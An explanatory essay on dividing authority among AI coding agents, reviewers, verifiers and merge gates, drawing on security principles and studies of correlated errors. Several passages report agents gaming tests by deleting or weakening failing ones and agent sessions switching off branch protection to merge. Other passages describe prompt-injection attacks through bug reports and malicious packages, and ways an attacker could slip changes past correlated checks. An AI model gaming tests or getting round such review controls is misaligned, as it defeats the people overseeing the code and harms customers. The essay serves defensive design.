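# Separating execution, review and verification in AI-assisted software development

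## Who does what when an AI agent changes software

Software teams have long divided the work of changing a program. One developer writes the change, a colleague reads it, a server runs the tests, and someone with the right permission releases the result into the product. An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and carries them out. These agents can now do most of the team's jobs, and one agent can do several at once. Separating execution, review and verification means assigning the writing, judging and checking of a change to different components with different authority, so that a fault in one does not by itself let a bad change reach users.

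Here, a component's authority is whatever its credentials and permissions let it do, regardless of its instructions. An agent told never to touch the customer database still has authority over it if the agent has the password.

Agents often have a lot of authority in practice, though the amount varies. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, the coding tools of 2026 independently run shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push branches (upload a line of work to the shared code store). Many developers also switch on a mode that accepts every action automatically. The agent then works with the developer's full permissions and little supervision.

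### One change, from request to release

A payment service might have a bug that sometimes charges customers twice. A customer's phone sends a request to charge a card, and the service charges it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. After a few seconds the phone sends the request again, and the service charges the card a second time. The usual fix is to give each purchase a unique key and have the service record the keys it has already charged, so that it can ignore repeated requests.

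The change starts as a task, in this case a bug report. A developer used to read the report, ask questions if it was vague, and work out exactly what had to stop happening. Now the developer can give an agent the issue number and tell it to fix the bug, and the agent reads the report. Developers also used to edit the code by hand and try the changes on their own machines. An agent does the same, but OWASP says agents routinely touch files outside the request, such as unrelated tests, server configuration and the lockfile, which pins the exact versions of the outside packages a project uses. Reviewers focused on the requested fix miss these extra changes, and OWASP calls this the most common way for review of agents' work to fail.

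The edits then go into a pull request, a change proposed for review before it is merged into the main code. The developer who made the change used to write its description. An agent can write both the change and the description, so the review can start from a summary written by the agent whose work is being reviewed.

Opening a pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests proposed changes. Machines did this long before agents existed, but people wrote the tests. Now an agent can write new tests or change existing ones. In the review that follows, a colleague used to read the changed lines and raise any objections. Bots now comment on pull requests too, and in some set-ups an AI approval can count toward merging.

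Merging copies the change into the protected branch, the version of the code from which the company builds its product. Someone with permission used to do this. Whether an agent can merge depends only on its credentials. An agent that runs with all of a developer's credentials can merge if the developer can.

The last two steps are build and release. The build, which turns source code into something that runs, was also automated before agents arrived, but people wrote the scripts that drive it. Agents now edit those scripts, which run without further prompting in a trusted environment. Release makes the result available to customers, and a release manager or the engineer on duty used to make that decision. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 92 studies of agents in software development and describes one from the car industry in which agents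 do the gatekeeping for releases. One agent works out a release strategy, and a second carries it out using only a fixed list of permitted actions. According to the review, that restriction was key to the company's adopting the system.

This is weak evidence that agents commonly release software. Only 13 of the 92 studies were done in industry. Of these, five concerned testing, two deployment and operations, and none coding. But the review left out company reports and blog posts, where industrial practice often appears first, so the count may well understate what firms are doing.

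### Names for the parts

The executor is the component that writes or changes code and runs commands to do so. The reviewer reads a proposed change and judges whether to accept it. The verifier produces checkable evidence about the change by testing, analysis or proof. Reviewing and verifying produce different results, though they are easy to confuse. A reviewer of the payment fix might conclude that the retry logic looks sound. A verifier would provide a test that sends the same purchase twice, along with the result, and anyone who doubts the result could rerun the test.

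The merge gate is the access-control software that admits a change to the protected branch only when set conditions are met, such as all tests passing and two named accounts approving. It doesn't need intelligence and works better without it. A human approver is a person who must decide before an action, change or release can go ahead. OWASP calls for human approval of every AI-generated change and does not accept an AI's review comments as a substitute. The orchestrator is the program that starts the agents, gives them their tasks and passes results between them.

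Most research systems already divide the work among roles like these. The most common design that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found has a planner, an executor and a reviewer, with an orchestrator directing the workflow. Designers separated the roles mostly to improve quality, because an agent with a narrow job gives more predictable output. The typical reviewer also runs the code and feeds the results back, so it verifies as well as reviews. Separate roles don't imply separate permissions, since three agents can share one machine and one access token and be separated only by their prompts.

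When two components differ in authority, there is a trust boundary between them, where data and requests must be checked as they cross. The bug report crosses a trust boundary because people with no rights over the code can write it, and a component with those rights reads it. The same is true of comments on pull requests, documentation, error messages, web pages and the release notes of outside packages.

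These crossings are dangerous because of prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Reviewers are as exposed to this as executors. A review bot reads pull requests from strangers, often while holding the organisation's secret keys, and OWASP warns that a malicious pull request can induce it to leak them. OWASP also advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next, since an injected instruction can pass from one agent to another.

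### Mistaken and compromised components

A component can fail in two quite different ways, and the payment bug can illustrate both.

In case A the agent is mistaken, meaning it errs without an adversary. It misreads "retried request" in the requirement as a retry within one login session, so it keeps the list of charged keys inside the session. This works if the phone retries while the customer stays logged in. But if the app restarts and the customer logs in again before the retry, the new session has an empty list and the service charges the card twice.

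In case B, an attacker has planted an instruction in the bug report, perhaps formatted so that human readers will not see it, telling the agent to add the attacker's malicious package to the project. OWASP describes this route, in which an attacker opens an issue with hidden instructions and waits for a developer to ask an agent to fix it. This agent is compromised, meaning that an adversary steers what it does.

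Reducing the agent's authority would barely help in case A, because the agent edited the file it was supposed to edit and used no permission it should have lacked. A second party would help if it went back to the requirement, formed its own view of what a retry is, and tested a retry after a fresh login. Because the agent isn't trying to get around the tests in cases like this, a test that catches the fault once will keep catching it.

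In Case B, by contrast, the fix for double charging may be flawless, so checking it against the requirement could find nothing wrong. The risk depends on what the agent can do once an attacker is directing it, especially whether it can add packages, reach the network or merge. The attacker can also adapt. If a check depends on a file that the agent can edit, the attacker can plant text instructing the agent to edit that file. The protection therefore has to be somewhere the agent has no authority to change.

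In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computers with no real protection often had plenty of features for preventing mistakes. These features could be good enough that anyone who got past them had probably done so on purpose, but Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it wrong to consider such systems at all secure. Similarly, a prompt that asks an agent to think twice before deleting something can help prevent mistakes but provides no security.

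OWASP reports that agents get tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail, weakening what the tests require, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. These count as mistakes when no adversary is present, but a check can't distinguish them from an attack. This is a reason to build protections against compromise even if one thinks attackers are rare. Protections against mistakes are much less effective against compromise. Somebody can carefully reread the retry logic and learn nothing about a harmful package whose code is in another repository.

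### Older rules for dividing power

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. An agent fixing a payment bug needs to edit the payment code and run its tests, but it doesn't need the keys for deploying the service. Limiting privileges reduces the damage an accident can do, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

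Separation of privilege is the idea that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to R. Needham in 1973, and point to bank safe-deposit boxes and to nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. When different programs, organisations or individuals hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. That protection is lost if one agent can use both the author's account and the approver's account.

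They add a third principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during recovery and maintenance. A merge gate that urgent fixes can bypass violates this principle. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look but may be fine.

Banks adopted a similar separation to prevent fraud. Under the maker-checker rule, one person enters a transaction and another must confirm it before it takes effect. The Clark–Wilson model of 1987 later turned this practice into rules for computer systems. SAMA's *Segregation of Functions* (2019), from the Saudi central bank, prohibits any single individual from having unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the branch, make the payment and account for it. Accounting is the easiest of these to overlook,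 but a person who can both move money and record its movement can hide a theft, much as an agent that can both change code and write the tests can hide a fault in the code.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Digitalisation and financial technology risks* (2026) applies the same idea to software, stating that in electronic banking no individual, agent or system should have the authority to change its own access privileges. The text concerns e-banking in general and was not written with AI agents in mind. A footnote concedes that this may be impossible for system administrators and asks for other strict controls on their accounts. Code repositories also have administrators, and an AI agent using an administrator's login can change the conditions of the merge gate. The Committee also cautions that straight-through processing, where a transaction runs from start to finish with no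 manual step, may make programming errors and fraud harder to detect early. Going from a bug report to a release with no manual step is much the same process.

The third tradition comes from software whose failure can kill people or lose spacecraft, and it defines independence in the most detail. IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional association, divided independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 on verification and validation. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, and the American space agency still uses the threefold division. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's handbook, requires independent checking for human spaceflight and for projects costing more than $1 billion over their lifetime, among others. The checkers cannot belong even to a company associated with the developer.

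Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test shared ones first, because a fault in a shared tool could hide a fault in the software. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and how, and that they report their findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without needing the developers' consent. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developers cannot weaken the check by cutting its funding. This matters because, according to a 1993 report on Space Shuttle software from the National Academies Press, large changes made against a tight deadline need more checking, yet deadlines and tight budgets push managers to cut it.

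Case A lacks technical independence, because a reviewer that starts from the executor's own summary ("retries are now safe") adopts the executor's misreading. Managerial independence would mean that the executor cannot choose which tests run or withhold a bad result. Financial independence translates more loosely to agents, perhaps into a rule that the orchestrator may not drop checks when a run gets slow or expensive. The IEEE's categories suit people, who bring different training and habits to a problem, but two copies of one language model could meet all these conditions and still misread the bug report in the same way.

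### When one agent holds every role

Suppose a team gives one agent an account that can edit, test, approve and merge, and every merge automatically triggers a build and a release.

In case A the agent reads the bug report, interprets "retry" narrowly and writes a fix. It then writes a test that sends the same charge twice in one session and expects only one charge to go through. The test passes. As reviewer, the agent compares the code with its own understanding of the task and approves it. The gate admits the change because its only conditions are passing tests and an approval. Some days later a customer loses signal during a purchase, restarts the app, logs in, tries again and pays twice. The records contain a fix, a test and a review, but all three rest on the same reading of one sentence in the bug report. OWASP considers such a test suite to have no value as independent assurance.

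In case B, the trouble starts earlier, when the agent follows the planted text and installs the package. Packages can carry scripts that run on installation, so the attacker's code may be running on the agent's machine, with the agent's credentials, before a pull request exists. The agent then fixes the double charge correctly, and the tests pass because none of them examines what the new package does. When the agent reviews the change, the planted text is still in its context and may well include an instruction to describe the package as a routine retry library. The agent approves and merges the change. The build server fetches the package, and the attacker's code ends up inside a service that handles card payments.

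A test written by someone else from the original requirement would probably have stopped case A, but it would have missed case B. Requiring a person to approve any new package could have stopped the release in case B, though case A would never have triggered that check. Both checks would have come too late for the installation script, which could only have been contained by limits on what the executor's own machine can reach.

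## How separate authority limits what one component can do

The agent in the payment example held every permission, so one planted instruction in a bug report was enough to get an attacker's code into production. Dividing the work among several components makes this attack harder only if the attacker must control more than one of them. One can check this by listing what each component can do and finding the smallest sets of components that could together ship a bad change.

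### Four ways to divide seven permissions

Seven permissions matter between the bug report and the release: reading the code, writing to a branch, changing the required tests, approving the change, merging it, signing the finished product so that customers' machines accept it, and publishing the product.

A single agent might have one access token, the secret string a program sends to the code server to prove its identity, and that token might carry all seven permissions. In a shared-token design, three agents are prompted to act as executor, reviewer and verifier, but they all use that same token. In a central-orchestrator design, each agent has its own identity with only the permissions its job needs, but the orchestrator that starts the agents keeps all their credentials. In an independent-gate design, no component holds another's credentials. A separate merge gate merges changes, and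 a small release service signs and publishes what is on the protected branch.

| Permission | Single agent | Shared token | Central orchestrator | Independent gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | agent | all three roles | all three identities, orchestrator | all three identities, gate, release service |
| Write a branch | agent | all three roles | executor, orchestrator | executor |
| Change required tests | agent | all three roles | verifier, orchestrator | verifier |
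| Approve | agent | all three roles | reviewer, orchestrator | reviewer |
| Merge | agent | all three roles | orchestrator | merge gate |
| Sign | agent | all three roles | orchestrator | release service |
| Publish | agent | all three roles | orchestrator | release service |
| **Smallest sets that can ship a bad change** | the agent, or anyone with the token | any one role, or anyone with the token | the orchestrator alone; or executor, reviewer and verifier together | executor, reviewer and verifier together; or the gate, the release service or an administrator alone |

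The bottom row assumes a change so bad that an uncompromised reviewer would reject it and an uncompromised verifier's tests would fail.

Three prompted roles that share a token protect no better than one agent if that token is stolen. Whoever has it can write, approve and merge a change without running any of the agents. Prompt injection may even get easier, because all three agents read text that outsiders can write, and an attacker who plants an instruction in any one of them can use all of the token's permissions.

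With separate identities under a central orchestrator, an executor steered by the planted bug report still can't approve its own change. But an attacker who controls the orchestrator can log in as the executor to write the change, as the reviewer to approve it, and as the verifier to report that the tests passed. The server's records will then show three different accounts acting in their assigned roles. If the orchestrator runs on a language model, it is also open to injection through the agents' output, so an attacker may not have to break into it directly. And if the executor runs shell commands on the machine where the orchestrator stores the keys, it may be able to read them and act as any of the agents, as it could with the shared token.

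With an independent gate, controlling the orchestrator is no longer enough to get a change approved or merged. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adds the condition that the executor's orchestration loop must not start, configure or terminate the verifier. Otherwise, an orchestrator with no credentials could still choose a lenient configuration for the verifier or end its run before a failing test finishes.

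Counting components can make an attack seem harder than it is, since control of one component may lead to control of another. A compromised executor writes the code that the reviewer reads, so it can hide an instruction to the reviewer in a comment. If both agents run on the same model, wording that compromised the executor may well work on the reviewer too. Tests also fail to detect some bad changes, such as the malicious package in case B, and then the attacker needs to control only the executor and the reviewer.

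### What still has to be trusted

Several components can each defeat the independent-gate design alone, and together they form its trusted base. The merge gate could admit anything. The release service could sign something that never passed through the gate. An administrator could change the merge conditions, create a second reviewer account or reset someone's password. The company that hosts the repository could do all of this, and so could whoever runs the service that issues the identities. If all three agents use one model, its supplier is also part of the trusted base, because a hidden fault in the model could influence the executor, the reviewer and the verifier together.

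So the design has at least as many single points of failure as one agent with one token, and probably more, but they are harder to attack. The gate and the release service can be short, fixed programs that contain no language model and never act on prose in a bug report. Administrators are people, and a company can keep their number small and their logins away from the agents.

Review can easily stop being separate from testing without anyone noticing. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, describes coding agents working through a developer's own account. While the repository had a merge gate, agent sessions submitted every approval that this account gave on colleagues' pull requests. Most came from a small script that confirmed CI had passed on the exact version and then approved it. Seventy-one merges into the main branch had only this script's approval. Such an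 approval adds no information beyond the test result, so a gate that requires both passing tests and an approval is in effect requiring the same thing twice.

The same credentials could also suspend the approval rule. Agent sessions made every change to the branch's protection that appears in the transcripts, including some that switched it off and on for individual merges. The transcripts would not show changes made through the website. The repository's controls worked while the team enforced them, but the records looked the same as they would under a working two-person rule. The code host offers remedies such as separate bot identities, but a team has to set them up.

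Shared accounts also make it hard to say how much authority agents have in general. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) follows 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools. For the tools that work most independently, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests but authorized fewer than 0.1% of the merges. However, the event logs show only who executed a merge, not who decided on it. An agent using a person's login presumably counts as that person, so agents' true share of merge decisions could be higher.

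Vendors' restrictions have a similar gap. GitHub, the code-hosting company, states in its documentation that its coding agent cannot approve or merge a pull request that it wrote. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which examines that documentation, finds that an agent session can nevertheless merge one on a user's instruction, once the repository's rules permit it. The restriction applies to one identity, so it does not cover an agent running on a laptop with a developer's token, which has a different identity.

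### The Clark–Wilson rules, applied to a repository

David Clark and David Wilson published their model in 1987 for businesses, which often care more about preventing improper changes to data than about keeping it secret. Only certified procedures can change protected data. To certify a procedure, someone vouches that it will leave valid data valid. The system then lets particular users run particular procedures on particular data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Data from outside stays untrusted until a certified procedure accepts it.

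In a code repository, the protected data is the protected branch and the conditions for merging into it. Pull requests count as outside data, whoever wrote them. The procedures are merging, building and releasing. Of the model's nine rules, the five marked C depend on a person's certification, and the computer enforces the four marked E.

| Rule | What the model requires | In a code repository |
|---|---|---|
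| C1 | A checking procedure confirms that the protected data is valid | A scheduled job rebuilds the protected branch, runs the tests and confirms that every merge has its approvals |
| C2 | Each procedure turns valid data into valid data | Someone vouches for the merge, build and release procedures |
| C3 | The list of who may do what keeps duties separate | No account can both write a change and approve it |
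| C4 | Every procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did | The gate appends each merge to a log that no agent can rewrite |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in outside data makes it valid or rejects it | The gate copes with any pull request, including a malicious one |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change the data | Nobody can push directly to the protected branch |
| E2 | Users run only the procedures listed for them, on the data listed for them | The reviewer's account can approve changes to the payment code and do nothing else there |
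| E3 | The system authenticates every user | Each agent logs in as itself |
| E4 | Only the certifier changes the list, and the certifier does not run the procedure | Whoever sets the merge conditions cannot merge |

The shared token violates E3 because the server can't tell which role is acting, and this makes C3 meaningless. The central orchestrator nominally satisfies E3, but a single program logs in as every role. At the fintech startup, the credentials used to approve changes could also be used to suspend the rule requiring approval, which E4 forbids.

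Rule C2 doesn't carry over to software as easily. A bank can define a valid state with arithmetic because its books must balance after every transaction, but no equivalent calculation defines a correct program. A merge gate can establish that the tests passed and that a named account approved the change, but neither fact shows that the program is correct. The mistaken fix in case A, which recorded charges only within one login session, could be merged into a repository that follows all nine rules. Stopping it depends on whether a second check detects the error that the first one missed.

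### How often two checks miss the same fault

Suppose the reviewer misses a fraction *a* of faulty changes and the verifier misses a fraction *b*, and a faulty change gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1−*a*)*b*(1−*b*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If a miss by the reviewer tells you nothing about whether the verifier will miss too, *r* is zero and the second term disappears. If they tend to miss the same faults, *r* is positive.

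The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − *ab*, and their standard deviations are √(*a*(1−*a*)) and √(*b*(1−*b*)). Substituting these into the definition and rearranging gives the formula.

If the reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes (*a* = 0.2) and the verifier misses 10% (*b* = 0.1), the square root is 0.12. Adding the reviewer to the verifier cuts the share of faulty changes that get through from 10% to 2% if the checks are independent (*r* = 0), but only to 8% if *r* = 0.5, because the second term adds 6 points. At *r* = ⅔, the highest value possible with these miss rates, the reviewer catches nothing that the verifier misses. When *r* is negative, each check is better at catching the faults that the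 other misses, and at *r* = −⅙ nothing gets past both.

Both miss rates stay the same throughout this example. A team that measures its reviewer and verifier separately, and finds that they catch 80% and 90% of faults, can't tell from those figures whether 2% or 8% will get through.

### What a second check costs

Checks also block some good changes. If two checks each independently block 5% of good changes, together they block 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). If they always block the same good changes, the total is only 5%. Correlation in false alarms therefore reduces the number of good changes blocked, even though correlation in missed faults lets more faults through.

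In Sion and April's main experiment, the executor wrote a correct program every time, but a gate acting on the raw results of their most thorough verification blocked that program in 14 of 15 runs. A defect in the software that ran the tests caused some of these blocks, but when they rescored the results without the defect, the gate still blocked 8 of 15.

Any mandatory check is also a veto, so an attacker who controls only the verifier can't ship a change but can block every one, including the fix for whatever let the attacker in. If *k* of *n* checkers must approve, an attacker needs to control *k* of them to get a bad change approved and *n* − *k* + 1 to block everything. With three checkers, requiring all three to approve means an attacker needs three to ship a bad change but only one to halt work, while requiring two means the attacker needs two for either. A team can also keep an emergency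 bypass, but whoever holds it must then be trusted too.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that keeping the teams apart would bring *r* close to zero. In their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

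In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same missile-launch decision program in Pascal, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. The versions then ran on a million random inputs, and a version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but multiple programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

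Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students disputed this. Their own experiments had produced different results, and they argued that good development practice could restore independence. Knight and Leveson replied that such conjectures need evidence.

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some problems are harder than others for nearly everyone. Suppose that 90% of faults are easy and each of two checks misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 82% of them. Each check then misses 10% of all faults. Even if the two checks decide independently on any given fault, they both miss 6.8% of faults, nearly seven times the 1% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.64.

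In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

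Most of the failing programs went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, for example when the points lie almost in a line. Programs written with different companies' tools made this same mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent tools for which Ron and colleagues could compute a correlation, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

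Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program accounted for 10,469 of the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

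In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, mostly smaller or older than today's best, on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. On average, about 66% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Taking a vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests a solution failed, which suggests that separating an executor from its reviewer by prompts alone does little to make their failures independent.

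### Do different models make the same errors when judging?

These experiments measured errors in writing code, whereas a reviewer judges existing code. Studies of language models as judges are closer to that task, although they mostly use text instead of code.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That ratio is close to what the correlation implies. Two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time, with *r* = 0.56, are both wrong about 4.8% of the time, against 0.64% if independent.

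Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation *r* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*). By this measure, the three top models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of five smaller open models, each with two styles of prompt, had a correlation of only 0.21, which made its ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. But the smaller models were much less accurate, so a low correlation isn't enough to make a good panel.

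The formula helps quantify the trade-off between a reviewer's accuracy and the independence of its errors. On the same 400 pairs, the six leading models in the study averaged an error rate of 11%, and the five small models averaged 34% with the better style of prompt. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. With those averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.3% of pairs, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. The small model is a slightly better second check, despite being much less accurate, because it mostly makes errors on different pairs. However, it would also object to many good changes, and the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3% correct) beat that of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%). I would conclude only that a second strong reviewer adds less than its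 accuracy suggests, not that a team should add weak reviewers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with somewhat older models from seven families. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent.

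Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But when Kohli simulated independent judges that made more errors on harder items, differences in difficulty explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this task.

Other studies measure how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. This matters to anyone who takes agreement as confirmation, but it isn't *r* and doesn't belong in the formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. When both models were wrong, more accurate models gave the same answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

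In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A merge gate that stops whenever any reviewer objects would preserve a lone correct objection, but with 15 reviewers of this quality it would stop most of the time for no good reason.

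Using a reviewer model from a different company therefore seems a weak way to lower *r*. Sion and April's verifier from another provider caught no more faults than one using the executor's own model. A model reviewing its own output may also favour it, but in case A the common cause is an ambiguous sentence in the bug report, which a model from any company could misread.

### When an adversary picks the change

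All of these rates are averages over some ordinary mix of cases, so they are a poor guide to how often the checks will stop an attacker. In the example with easy and hard faults, the two checks together miss 6.8% of all faults but 67% of the hard ones. An attacker who knows which faults are hard will submit only those, so the 67% rate is the one that applies.

An attacker who doesn't know which bad changes will pass review can try many. If two independent checks together let through 2% of bad changes, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one past both. The defenders might notice 100 suspicious pull requests, but if the reviewer is a publicly available model with a guessable prompt, the attacker can test changes on a private copy and submit only the one that worked.

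Independence also seems to weaken on unusual inputs, which are a natural place to hide an attack. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The share of pairs that failed together more often than chance rose from 66% on ordinary tests to 72% on edge cases, and the average overlap rose more sharply. This evidence is only indirect, because their edge cases weren't attacks.

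Even a low measured correlation among judges' votes can mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the trusted labels to increase the share of cases in which judges with a shared bias had backed the wrong answer. With a fifth of the labels altered, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges appeared to be worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, but their majority decisions became less reliable. A team that monitored only the average correlation would have thought its checks were improving.

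The bottom row of the permission table applies only if uncompromised checks catch the bad change. If an attacker finds a bad change that both checks miss, they need to control only the executor, because the reviewer will approve the change, the verifier will report a pass, and the gate will merge it as designed.

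## The executor: writing and running code with limited permissions

The executor is the component an attacker is most likely to compromise, because it reads text that strangers can write and also runs commands. A reviewer reads much of the same text but can judge a change without running anything, while an executor has to build and run the program to find out whether a fix works.

An attacker can therefore exploit a routine task, such as installing a package, without needing the agent to obey an obviously suspicious instruction. In a case described by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the coding agent Cursor's safeguards stopped a command planted in a GitHub issue. But Cursor installed a harmful Python package that arrived through a pull request, and the package's hidden code ran during installation.

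Training models to ignore planted instructions helps, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. In coding environments, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others.

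Filtering out suspicious text is also difficult. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub comes mostly from projects directing their own agents. A filter that removed all of it would remove many legitimate instructions. It is safer to assume that some attacks will steer the executor, and to limit what it can do when that happens.

### Limiting what the executor can reach

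In case B of the payment example, the bug report contains a hidden instruction to add a package. The package can do harm twice, first when its installation script runs on the executor's machine and later when its code runs inside the payment service. Most limits on the executor address the first harm, and only a few affect the second.

The executor should have its own account on the code server, one that can push a branch and open a pull request but can't approve or merge. The planted instruction then can't make the agent merge the package using the developer's login. The executor also needs its own user account on the computer where it runs. Otherwise the installation script can read the developer's files and use any passwords or keys it finds there. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) recommends a separate user account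 where possible. Separate accounts don't stop the script from running or keep the package out of the pull request.

A disposable sandbox limits what the script can do once it runs. A sandbox is an environment, such as a virtual machine, that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. NVIDIA argues that the operating system must enforce these restrictions. The agent's own program can inspect a command before running it, but it can't control what the command does next. A permitted command that installs packages can start the attacker's script, which can start other programs. The operating system's restrictions apply to all of them. NVIDIA also recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so that a flaw in that kernel doesn't expose the host machine.

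In case B, the sandbox prevents the script from reading the developer's keys or editing the files that run whenever the developer opens a terminal. Edits to those files would let the attacker return later. Deleting the sandbox after the task removes anything the script installed there. But the script can still read the payment code, because the executor needs that code to fix the bug. Anything the executor has pushed to the code server also remains after the sandbox is deleted.

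The sandbox also has to contain the coding tool itself. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports that Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, possibly reaching as many as 5,000 users. The altered extension gathered details of each developer's computer and tried to install a backdoor. Uninstalling such an extension may leave the backdoor in place, so Thoughtworks advises companies to be ready to wipe entire workstations. If an extension creates a sandbox only for the agent's commands, the extension itself runs outside it. NVIDIA therefore recommends running the whole code editor in the sandbox, including its extensions and startup scripts.

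Restricting the executor to its own branch stops it from pushing the package to the protected branch, or adding it to a colleague's branch after a reviewer has approved the work there. The package can still reach CI through the executor's own pull request, which CI usually builds and tests before anyone has approved it. The installation script may then run again on CI's machines, with access to any secrets they hold. CI jobs that run unapproved code should therefore not have access to valuable secrets.

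NVIDIA considers network restrictions mandatory. If the sandbox can connect only to approved addresses, the installation script can't send the payment code to the attacker's server or open a connection for remote control. The restriction must also cover DNS, the system that translates site names into numerical addresses, because a program can smuggle out data in the names it looks up. The malicious package may come from the same public registry as the project's legitimate packages, so a team also needs rules about packages to block it. OWASP suggests a list of approved packages and a minimum age for new ones. Data can also escape through the code server, which is an approved address, for instance if a steered agent copies a secret into a public pull request.

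Credentials should expire quickly and stay out of the executor's reach. For example, a small program outside the sandbox can add the access token to the executor's requests as they leave. Neither the model nor the installation script holds the token, so the attacker can't copy it and use it elsewhere. The script can still send requests through that program during the task, so the token also needs narrow permissions. Even a one-day expiry can be too long. Thoughtworks cites research by the security firm Wiz on a group that attacked several developer tools and used the stolen credentials within hours.

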